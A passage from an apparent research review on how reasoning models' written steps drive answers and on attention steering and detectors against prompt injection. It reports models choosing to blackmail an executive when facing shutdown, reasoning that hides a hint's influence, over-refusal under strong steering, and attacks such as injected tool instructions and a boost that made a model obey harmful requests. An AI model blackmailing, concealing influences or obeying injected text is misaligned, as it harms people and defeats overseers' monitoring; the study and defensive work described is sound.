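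The model also has to keep track of who wrote what. Rules, requests, web pages and its own reasoning all arrive in one stream of tokens, with markers between them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes to estimate how strongly a model registers a piece of text as its own reasoning, and found that planted text succeeds more often when this signal is strong. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% where the signal was weakest to 90% where it was strongest, according to Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*

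### Three ways to find the steps that matter

Bogdan and colleagues looked for what they call thought anchors, the sentences that steer the rest of a model's reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect response. Another language model sorted the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% stated plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty or a decision to go back and try again.

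To measure a sentence's effect on the answer, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write something else instead. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. The importance of a sentence *S* is then the difference between the two sets of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S\ \text{replaced})\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S\ \text{kept})\,\big]$$

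The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when both sets contain the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes diverge.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in four bits and its initial zero does not count. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives to this sentence, three of which led to a wrong answer.

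Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model had planned the calculation but not yet done it. It also makes calculations look like the most important sentences. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts. Both results can be right, because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that moment, but the plan may already have made the calculation almost certain.

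Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated this attention on a few sentences. Heads that did so more strongly on one half of the problems tended to do so on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention tended to attend to the same sentences (0.60), though randomly chosen heads also overlapped fairly well (0.45). Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and least to calculations.

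The researchers switched off some of these heads to test whether the model needs them. Removing 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no clear difference. Removing the 512 narrowest cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 others, matched by layer, cut it to 37%. The narrow heads therefore matter somewhat more than the others, but removing the others caused a drop about three quarters as large.

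Their remaining method blocks attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. This shows direct links between steps. In the binary problem, blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model first doubted its answer of 20, strongly affected its predictions in sentence 43, where it arrived at 19 instead, and in sentence 66, where it explained the difference.

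A sentence's rank by one of the three methods is a poor guide to its rank by another. The rank correlation between resampling and blocked attention averaged 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Receiver-head scores correlated at 0.22 with resampling and 0.19 with blocked attention. The correlations were positive in nearly every response, and Bogdan and colleagues consider the 0.20 correlation substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

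The methods agree better on which types of sentence matter, except for self-checks. These receive a lot of attention from receiver heads, but the answer changes little when the model writes something else in their place. Attention is an unreliable measure of influence for reasoning steps, as it is for words in the prompt.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, because later sentences compete with more text for attention but are also closer to the sentences that attend to them. Blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The methods also do not fully account for cases where the model would have reached the same conclusion by another route.

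### Replications and corrections

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and attention measurements on an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, and the same types of sentence stood out. Training to reason seemed to have sharpened the receiver heads' focus in the Qwen-based model, where the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model, but the Llama-based model showed no such difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to stop others from training on a model's reasoning, applied the receiver-head score to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series. Many of the high-scoring sentences were again plans or reflections.

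Evidence on the attention-blocking method is less favourable. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labelled the links between steps in about 1,300 responses, such as one step being a premise of another or correcting it. For QwQ-32B, blocking scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. The scores may mostly reflect how far apart the steps are, or the model may not use the links that a reader finds in its text. The second possibility would be a more serious problem for anyone who wants to follow the model's reasoning by reading it.

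*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared attention blocking with its main method, which deletes a step from the text and measures how much less likely the later steps become. Across four models and five sets of questions, deletion explained the models' behaviour better, by up to 15–30% on school mathematics. However, the researchers judged both methods by how the model reacts to changes in its steps, which favours deletion because it works by making such changes.

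### When the answer settles

A model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only responses in which the reasoning had made the model much more confident, and in these, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

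Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Both then questioned and rechecked the answer, with almost no effect on it. An overseer who reads mainly the end of the reasoning may therefore see a review that looks careful but had little influence on the answer.

Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is uneven because they removed all the later text when they changed the earlier numbers, but left the earlier text intact when they changed the later ones. Late steps may contribute little when nobody interferes, but someone who can rewrite them can still change the conclusion,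 as happened in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were altered.

The jump may also come later than the real decision, because Scalena and colleagues find it by forcing answers. In the binary problem, this method would probably place the jump near sentence 41, where the model works out the answer, 19, although the plan in sentence 13 had already made that answer likely.

An operator can detect the jump without repeatedly interrupting the model. Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether it had no answer, a temporary guess or its final answer. Stopping the model when a classifier detected a final answer shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, with little loss of accuracy.

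### What happens when someone edits a step

*ReasoningFlow* traced the incorrect steps of several reasoning models and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The models made these mistakes on their own. Researchers test more directly whether an answer depends on a step by inserting a mistake and observing what the model does next.

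*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) used a task in which every correct step is known. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the model tracks them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. If the final answer matched what the remaining swaps would produce from the wrong arrangement, the model had followed the edit.

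| Model | Followed the edit | Followed it when the model's own steps had been correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3 14B | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The right-hand column covers only problems on which the model, without the edit, had tracked the letters correctly up to that point. This restriction matters because a model that cannot track swaps cannot follow an edit either. Across all 25 models in the study, how often a model followed edits correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy on the steps. Even when Xin compared only problems the models had tracked correctly, the larger of the capable models followed edits more often.

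No model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of trials, and the best models almost never did. Without written steps, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps. On problems with two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose with model size, reaching 58% in Qwen3 14B. Xin expects models to depend less on their written steps as they learn to do more of the work internally.

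von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found almost the opposite. They edited the reasoning of nine models trained to reason at length, using problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models could solve. Some edits inserted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. After each edit the model continued eight times, and in most cases at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Earlier edits did more damage, and the smallest model recovered least often.

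Xin suggests that such results can differ because an arithmetic mistake contradicts the question, which the model can still read, whereas a wrong arrangement of letters looks as valid as the right one. Xin argues that a model could recover only by redoing every swap from the start. But redoing a single swap would expose the error, because the edit changes only one arrangement and apparently leaves the correct one just before it in the text. Two other differences may matter more. Xin turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning, and the models had worked examples in a fixed format that left no obvious place to point out an error.

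Such objections seem to help models recover. After a planted false fact, one model in the study by von Recum and colleagues wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and continued correctly. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose after every kind of edit except a paraphrase that kept the content of the reasoning but made it sound more confident. After that paraphrase, the share fell to about 8%, several models wrote around 60% less reasoning, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, though it stayed high. Someone who can rewrite a model's reasoning may therefore make the model less careful without adding anything false.

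Adding the word "Wait" after an edit improved recovery on the logic problems, usually by a few percentage points, but by 20.5 points when the edit had introduced an unrelated topic near the start. More doubt doesn't always help, however. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that early, isolated changes of course often accompany success, while late clusters of them accompany wrong answers. Recovery can also require much longer reasoning. After a passage of irrelevant text, QwQ-32B's reasoning was on average 167% longer than the original.

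The result also depends on how natural an edit looks. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four open models in a scenario like the one Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5, in which an assistant facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns or other options. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other responses had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar messages that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

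The difference was smaller immediately after the insertion. Handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 65% of blackmail cases, and sentences the model had generated did so in 67%. The models may therefore have followed many of the handwritten sentences at first and later returned to their earlier plans. Studies that insert handwritten text can underestimate how much a decision depends on the reasoning, because the model may not follow an edit that sounds out of place.

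Models rarely report that someone has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four large open models in half of their trials and asked the models whether it had changed. The models usually did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without a warning that edits were possible, they performed at chance. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, which suggests that they notice odd text rather than recognise their own writing.

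When the researchers told the models that one step had changed and asked which, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of trials on general-knowledge questions, but a paraphrased or missing step in less than 10%. An operator therefore cannot rely on the model to report tampering. These results are compatible with the recoveries that von Recum and colleagues observed, since a model can correct a mistake without concluding that someone else put it there.

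All these edits require writing inside the model's reasoning. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading closed models because the interfaces of those models do not allow this. Mainly the companies that run those models have this kind of control over them.

### Stated reasons and hidden causes

Even if an answer depends on the written steps, the steps may leave out something that influenced it. An overseer could give too much weight to a stated reason or miss an influence the model never mentions.

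Macar and colleagues found that one reason models gave in the blackmail scenario probably had little effect on what they did. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which suggest that they act to protect themselves. To test this, the researchers had to correct a weakness in the original resampling method. When a sentence is removed, the model often expresses the same idea later, so removing it once can make an important idea look unimportant. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning.

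Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. When sentences were removed only once, all types looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues do not conclude that the models lacked a drive for self-preservation, since such a drive could act without appearing in the text. They also started only from responses that ended in blackmail. Still, an overseer who treated the self-preservation statements as the cause would probably miss the sentences that mattered more to the decision.

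To study influences that a model's reasoning doesn't mention, the same researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

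The more of the reasoning the researchers copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the responses they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and each resulting step can look reasonable. In these cases the written steps do lead to the answer, but they don't show why the model chose them.

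Xin's results therefore do not settle whether written reasoning is honest. If an answer follows an edit to the reasoning, it depends on that text, but the text may still omit other influences. Xin's review of other work suggests that size alone does not improve disclosure. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared twelve open-weight reasoning models and found that training method and model family were better predictors of whether a model acknowledged a hint than parameter count was. Xin also cites evidence that reasoning is easier to monitor when the model needs it to complete the task. This helps somewhat with long, difficult tasks, but less with simple choices or with steps that a model can take without writing them down, as the Claude models did in the J-space experiments. A model may also write that an instruction is risky and follow it anyway, so even an accurate statement in the reasoning does not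 guarantee safe behaviour.

Comparing many responses can reveal influences that no single response mentions. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé. Models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender in such decisions. The researchers grouped similar sentences from thousands of responses and estimated how much each group affected the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified, for example, pushed the decision towards rejection.

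They then compared responses for names typical of Black women and of white men. Some arguments appeared more often for one group than for the other, and these differences tended to match the direction of the bias. On average, the arguments accounted for 77.5% of the effect of the name, although the statistical link was significant for only five of the eight résumés. An overseer reading one rejection would see an ordinary argument about qualifications. Detecting the bias requires comparing how often the model uses that argument for each group, which takes far more computation than reading a single response.

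## Theory and trials of raising attention to instructions

Like a long prompt, long reasoning adds text that competes with a developer's instructions for attention. An operator with access to the model's internals can respond by raising attention to the instructions at every step. In theory and in most trials, this makes models follow instructions more often. But it can make them overlook other text they need, and it increases the influence of whatever text the operator marks, including a harmful instruction.

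### Instructions and context as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified transformer from an earlier framework, Logicbreaks. It keeps a list of facts that hold, and the prompt supplies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that one". For example, a developer's instruction might supply the rule that a request for a customer's address leads to a refusal. At each step, attention selects the rules whose conditions hold, weights them equally and adds their conclusions to the list.

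Suppose that *m* of these rules come from the instructions and *k* come from everything else, including the user's question, any text from an attacker and the model's own earlier steps. A competing rule can override the instructions by erasing an established fact, inserting a fact that no rule supports, or cancelling an instruction's conclusion. Its effect is its attention weight multiplied by the strength of its content, much as a real attention head multiplies weights by values.

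The operator now adds a bias *B* to the score of every instruction rule. This reduces the weight of each competing rule from 1/(*m* + *k*) to 1/(*m*$e^B$ + *k*). To have the same effect as before, a competing rule needs stronger content, by a factor of

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With *m* = 2, *k* = 8 and *B* = 2, the factor is (2 × 7.39 + 8)/10, or about 2.3. It approaches its ceiling of $e^2$, about 7.4, only when nearly all the applicable rules come from the instructions. The instructions' share of the attention mass rises from 20% to 65%, and the share of everything else falls by the same factor of 2.3, from 80% to 35%.

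If the same two instruction rules face 98 competing rules, the factor is only 1.13. The model's own output lowers it further, because each step adds at least one competing rule. A fixed bias therefore gives the least protection in long texts.

Even a large factor only makes an override harder, because an attacker can repeat the overriding text and the repetitions combine in strength. Guardieiro and colleagues checked this with a small transformer that had learned to apply such rules. A larger bias increased the number of repetitions needed to erase a fact or suppress a rule, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Repetition did not reliably insert unsupported facts, so they could test that failure only indirectly. For cancelled instructions, they prove a different bound, which guarantees nothing once *k* is large enough.

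### Why a large bias hides useful details

The bias weakens an attacker's rule and a useful detail in the user's question by the same factor, because both count towards *k*. In the theory, a fact counts as true once the contributions to it add up to at least two thirds. If each rule contributes exactly 1 without a bias, a competing rule contributes only 1/2.3, or 0.44, in the example with *B* = 2. This is below the threshold, so if the answer needs a detail that only one such rule supplies, the model misses it.

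The operator could save the detail by keeping *B* below about 1.25, but an override would then need to be only 1.5 times as strong to succeed. Under these assumptions, 1.5 is the limit for any *m* and *k*, because the same factor measures both the protection and the loss. An operator could exceed this limit only if several rules supported each detail, or if each rule contributed more to begin with.

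The theory leaves out much of what happens in a real transformer. It gives all applicable rules the same score, so an attacker can add rules or strengthen their content but cannot make a rule attract more attention. Real attackers can do this, as in the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, where the added text drew more and more attention away from the request without getting longer.

The theory also assumes that the bias is smaller than the gap in scores between rules that apply and rules that don't. With a larger bias, an irrelevant instruction could outweigh relevant context, and a model might refuse a harmless request because of a rule about harmful ones. The theory also describes a single attention step with facts that are either true or false. A real model has dozens of layers, and each layer copies information between positions, so text outside the marked instruction carries some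 of the instruction's content. The theory explains why a bias should help and why too much should hurt, but the factor of 2.3 does not predict the effect in any real model.

### Where each method intervenes

Zhang and colleagues developed PASTA, the oldest of the main methods, in 2023. In selected attention heads, it divides the attention weights of all unmarked text by 100 and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. To choose the heads, the researchers steer each one in turn on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keep the heads that help on every task.

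Later methods avoid this search or act on a different part of the attention step. SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025, *Spotlight Your Instructions*) acts only when the marked text receives less than a target share of attention. Guardieiro and colleagues' InstaBoost adds a constant bias. SEKA (*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*) changes the keys of marked tokens before the model computes any scores. V-Steer (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*) changes the values. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rescales the outputs of selected heads.

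| Method | What it changes | Which heads |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Attention weights of all unmarked text, divided by 100 | Selected by testing |
| SpotLight | Scores of marked text, by as much as a target share requires | All |
| InstaBoost | Scores of marked text, by a constant | All |
| SEKA | Keys of marked text, along learned directions | Those most sensitive to relevance |
| V-Steer | Values of the privileged and the conflicting text | Those that favour the conflicting text |
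| AttentionSwitch | The whole output of a head | A learned 20% |

If the marked text has a share $\psi_i$ at position *i* and the target is $\psi^*$, SpotLight adds the bias

$$B_i = \ln\frac{\psi^*}{\psi_i}$$

whenever $\psi_i$ is below the target. With a target of 10%, an instruction with 1% of the attention gets a bias of ln 10, or about 2.3. After the softmax its share is 9.2%, slightly short of the target. An instruction that already has 10% gets no bias, whereas a constant bias of 2.3 would raise it to 53%. SpotLight thus gives the most help where dilution has done the most damage.

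PASTA raises attention to the instruction much more than SpotLight and InstaBoost do. In the heads it steers, an instruction with 10% of the attention rises to 92%. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head made the model worse than no steering, while SpotLight and InstaBoost work when applied to every head. Guardieiro and colleagues add that a small constant bias barely changes heads that hardly attend to the instruction, which makes it less important to choose which heads to steer.

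To find useful directions for SEKA, its developers compare the keys of a passage when the question is about that passage and when it is about something else. In simplified form, the new key is

$$k' = k + g\,P k$$

where *P* extracts the part of the key that lies along those directions and *g* sets the strength.

### Gains and losses in the trials

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on two models from the early 2020s, LLaMA 7B and GPT-J. Across four tasks, LLaMA's average score rose from 67 to 86 when they chose the heads using other tasks, and to 95 when they also used examples from the task itself. With GPT-J, they emphasised an instruction to state a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 29% to 92%, but the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The theory predicts this kind of loss of content when the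 bias is too strong.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with a target attention share of 10%. On a standard test of formatting instructions, such as a minimum length, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it.

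The models also received a list of harmful topics to refuse. SpotLight raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 6.2%, and at the 10% target the models still answered about as many harmless requests as before. Higher targets increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request in the test.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B with 15 tasks. Six tasks required the model to express an emotion, and four required it to answer as if it sought power or wealth. The other five called for factual or truthful answers, less toxic text, or compliance with harmful requests. The table gives average success rates.

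| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power or wealth | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Factual and truthful answers | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Less toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

Compared with the instruction alone, InstaBoost made by far the largest difference to compliance with harmful requests, and the next largest to expressing an emotion. It did not improve factual answers, where the instruction only told the model to pick the correct option or answer, and more attention to that cannot supply missing knowledge. The comparison with PASTA also somewhat favours InstaBoost, because Guardieiro and colleagues tuned InstaBoost's strength for each task but kept PASTA's fixed.

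They also had another language model rate the answers for fluency and relevance. Activation steering tended to make the text incoherent at high strengths, while too much attention to the instruction made it irrelevant. In one test, the model was asked how it would define art and instructed to sound sad. With a SpotLight target of 40%, it described its sadness and never mentioned a definition. With InstaBoost, it still answered at a bias of about 2.9, close to the highest setting. But a 40% target is four times what Venkateswaran and Contractor use, and the model answered the question with SpotLight at 20%.

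SEKA's developers used tasks similar to PASTA's on five newer models. In one task, the prompt gave an outdated fact followed by a current one, and the developers chose the current fact for emphasis. Qwen3 8B preferred the current fact in 39% of cases with no emphasis, 56% with asterisks around it, 93% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. On Gemma 3 12B, PASTA reached 68% and SEKA 99%. The choice of directions and heads mattered a great deal on some tasks. Qwen3 4B scored 91 on a pronoun-replacement task without steering, but 37 when the developers used random directions in every head.

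They also gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually find such answers more easily near the beginning or end of a text. Marking the middle passages reversed this pattern, but marking all 30 could make models slightly worse at finding answers in the middle. Emphasis works by contrast, so an operator gains little by marking every rule and document as important.

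### Changing values instead of weights

Zeng and colleagues avoid changing attention weights because raising attention to one passage reduces attention to all the others, including text unrelated to the conflict, whereas multiplying a token's value vector changes only that token's contribution.

Their other reason is speed, because fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, and a method that edits the weights has to build that table at every step. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention steering took 24.7 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.3 without steering and 10.4 with V-Steer. SEKA avoids this by editing keys, and added 0.03 seconds to an answer that took 0.55 seconds.

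V-Steer first runs the model on the whole prompt to find the first word of its answer. For each attention head, it calculates how much the privileged text and the conflicting text each contribute to that word's score. In heads where the conflicting text contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the stored values of the privileged text by 3.5 and those of the conflicting text by 0.25. The model then writes its answer using the edited values.

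One benchmark gives models a system message, which carries the developer's instructions, and a user message that contradicts it, for instance about which language to use. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B followed the system message in 4–18% of cases. V-Steer raised this to 70–92%. When a sentence telling the model to obey the system message was added instead, the rate was at most 32%. Zeng and colleagues also tried PASTA's method of changing attention weights, on either the same heads as V-Steer or all heads, and reached 58–79%.

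*"Important You should give me full credits!"* (2026), a study of prompt injection against automatic graders, reports that a defensive instruction that receives more attention does not necessarily suppress an injected one better, which is another reason not to rely on attention alone.

V-Steer did less well on a broader benchmark that includes safety tasks and tools. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 11 to 38 with V-Steer, and to 48 when the prompt also stated which instructions had priority. Without steering, the model scored 56 when the instructions agreed. With V-Steer, its resistance to task hijacking rose from 19% to 59%, but its protection against the extraction of hidden information rose only from 11% to 19%.

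When instructions were hidden in a tool's output, the score stayed at zero with V-Steer alone and reached 11% with the added prompt. This is a serious weakness because such instructions are a common form of prompt injection. But the model also scored zero when the tool's output agreed with its instructions, which suggests that the format of the task caused part of the failure.

Steering also lowered scores when instructions did not conflict. On tasks where the two instructions agreed, the score for resisting hijacking fell from 66% to 58%. A cruder version, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 66.1% to 57.6%. Cutting the user message's values by 25% instead of 75% limited the drop to 1.9 points, and the model still followed the system message in 61% of conflicts, up from 7%.

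Zeng and colleagues found that, at extreme strengths, some hijacking attempts failed only because the model had stopped writing coherent text. A test that counts every failed attack as a success for the defence could therefore give a misleadingly high score.

### Separating instructions from data

Steering corrects a model that has already learned to treat all text alike. Developers can instead train a model to prioritize some sources of text over others. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the best such training roughly matched V-Steer with an added prompt overall but did better on safety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.5% on safety tasks after training on conflicts built from real system prompts, compared with 54% for V-Steer with an added prompt and 75% for the cruder version with a prompt.

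Another option is to build the distinction between instructions and data into the input. Most models use the same vector for a word whether it appears in an instruction or in a web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every token that belongs to data. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn would change (3, 1) into (−1, 3). A rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so the words in a document keep their relations to one another, but each is now marked as data.

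The rotation adds no parameters, but the model has to learn from examples how to use it. Zverev and colleagues report that a range of models trained this way separated instructions from data substantially better, without a loss of performance. The models also resisted prompt injection better on standard benchmarks, even though the training did not target safety. An outsider who writes a web page cannot undo the rotation, because the operator's software applies it after the text arrives.

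Better benchmark scores do not guarantee protection against prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a transformer cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if it represents instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. It compares such models to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, which needed several kinds of defence in combination.

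The proof does not show how often attacks must succeed or what a model with enforced separation could achieve. ASIDE separates the two kinds of text at the input, but the later layers still process them together. Whether the model ignores a command in rotated text depends on what it learned, so the rotation clearly marks the text but does not itself stop the model from following the command.

### When the privileged text is wrong

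For every method that marks text, someone must choose which text to mark. In the trials, the researchers usually chose, marking either an instruction they wanted the model to follow or a passage they knew to be correct. An operator could mark the system message automatically, but many prompts mix instructions with other material, and some instructions come from the user.

Zeng and colleagues tried to find the conflicting passages from the model's own attention by sorting the heads of one layer into two groups according to where they attended. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in 34% of the simplest conflicts, compared with 83% when the researchers marked the whole system and user messages. Having another language model find the passages worked almost as well as exact labels if that model was first given an example. But that model would also have to read the attacker's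 text, so it might be open to attack.

InstaBoost can also strengthen harmful instructions. In the tasks in the last row of its results, the marked instruction told the model to comply even if the answer might do harm. The instruction alone never worked, but boosting it made Llama 3 8B comply with 59% of the harmful requests. Guardieiro and colleagues count this as successful steering, and it does demonstrate control over the model. But if the method is used as a safeguard, anyone who can choose the marked text, or insert their own words into it, gains the same advantage over the model's training as a developer would.

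Attention steering is not especially powerful for someone who already controls a model's internals. In the same tests, adding a random vector to the internal state produced compliance in 83% of cases. The greater danger may be an honest mistake, such as writing software that copies a customer's message or a web page into the system prompt and then boosts attention to the whole prompt. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising adversarial text to future work.

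Operators can also use V-Steer to favour either side of a conflict between instructions. Zeng and colleagues put two contradictory demands in one user message, one from a chief executive and one from an intern. Llama 3.1 8B followed the executive in 42% of the simpler cases. When they boosted the intern's demand and suppressed the executive's, the rate fell to 15%. The method enforces whichever ranking the operator supplies, whether or not it is right.

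### Attackers who know the defence

AttentionSwitch avoids the problem of marking text because it learns from examples which heads to strengthen or weaken. For a head with query *q*, it multiplies the output by

$$c = \exp\!\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde q \cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

where $\tilde q$ is the query after rescaling to a standard size, *w* and *b* are learned, *g* is a fixed curve and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A value above 1 amplifies the head and a value below 1 weakens it. The shares of attention within the head stay the same, so AttentionSwitch changes how much a head's focus counts and not where the head looks.

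Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and tested it on five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. On average, the models rejected 71% of these prompts without a defence and 97% with it. With the defence, they answered 98% of ordinary requests, down from 99%, and their general knowledge scores did not change. Wrongful refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous rose from 8.6% to 10.1%. Training on 120 prompts raised rejections to 99% and wrongful refusals to 13%.

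Those attacks did not adapt to the defence. Obidov and colleagues therefore ran two automated attacks against the defended models. One searched for added text that would break the model, and the other kept rewriting the request in response to the model's answers. The defended models rejected 85% of these attempts on average, compared with 59% for the same models without the defence. The gains varied widely. Against the rewriting attack, the rejection rate rose from 71% to 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 47% to 92% for Vicuna 13B.

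The main trials of the other five methods included no comparable test. PASTA and SEKA were not tested against any attacks, and V-Steer was tested on fixed conflicts from benchmarks. Hu and colleagues did test attention sharpening in this way, but their attack and the two used against AttentionSwitch were existing methods applied to a defended model. An attacker might do better with text designed for the specific defence, such as text that produces queries that make AttentionSwitch weaken the wrong heads.

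## Tests of detectors that read attention and internal states

An operator can also leave the model's attention unchanged and monitor it for signs of an attack. If a detector finds them before the model answers, the operator can block the prompt or stop an agent from acting. Most of this research concerns prompt injection. Several detectors are almost perfect on short prompts, but their scores on longer agent tasks depend heavily on their training data. A detector that finds nearly every injection may still be poor at predicting which ones the model will follow.

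### How Attention Tracker works

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) at IBM Research and National Taiwan University found that a prompt injection draws some of a model's attention heads away from the original instruction. They measured attention at the last token of the prompt, as Hu and colleagues did for jailbreaks. The types of attack that succeeded more often also drew away more attention.

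To build a detector, they first looked for the heads that show this effect most clearly. They gave the model a simple instruction with 30 random sentences, and then with the same sentences plus an injected instruction. For each head, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the attention mass on the original instruction, and kept the head if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

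with *k* = 4. Only heads in which the two sets of prompts hardly overlap meet this condition. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of the heads do, or roughly three out of 1,024.

For each new prompt, the detector averages the instruction's attention mass over the set *H* of chosen heads:

$$\text{focus score} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} M^{h}(\text{instruction})$$

It flags the prompt if the score is below a threshold that the operator has set.

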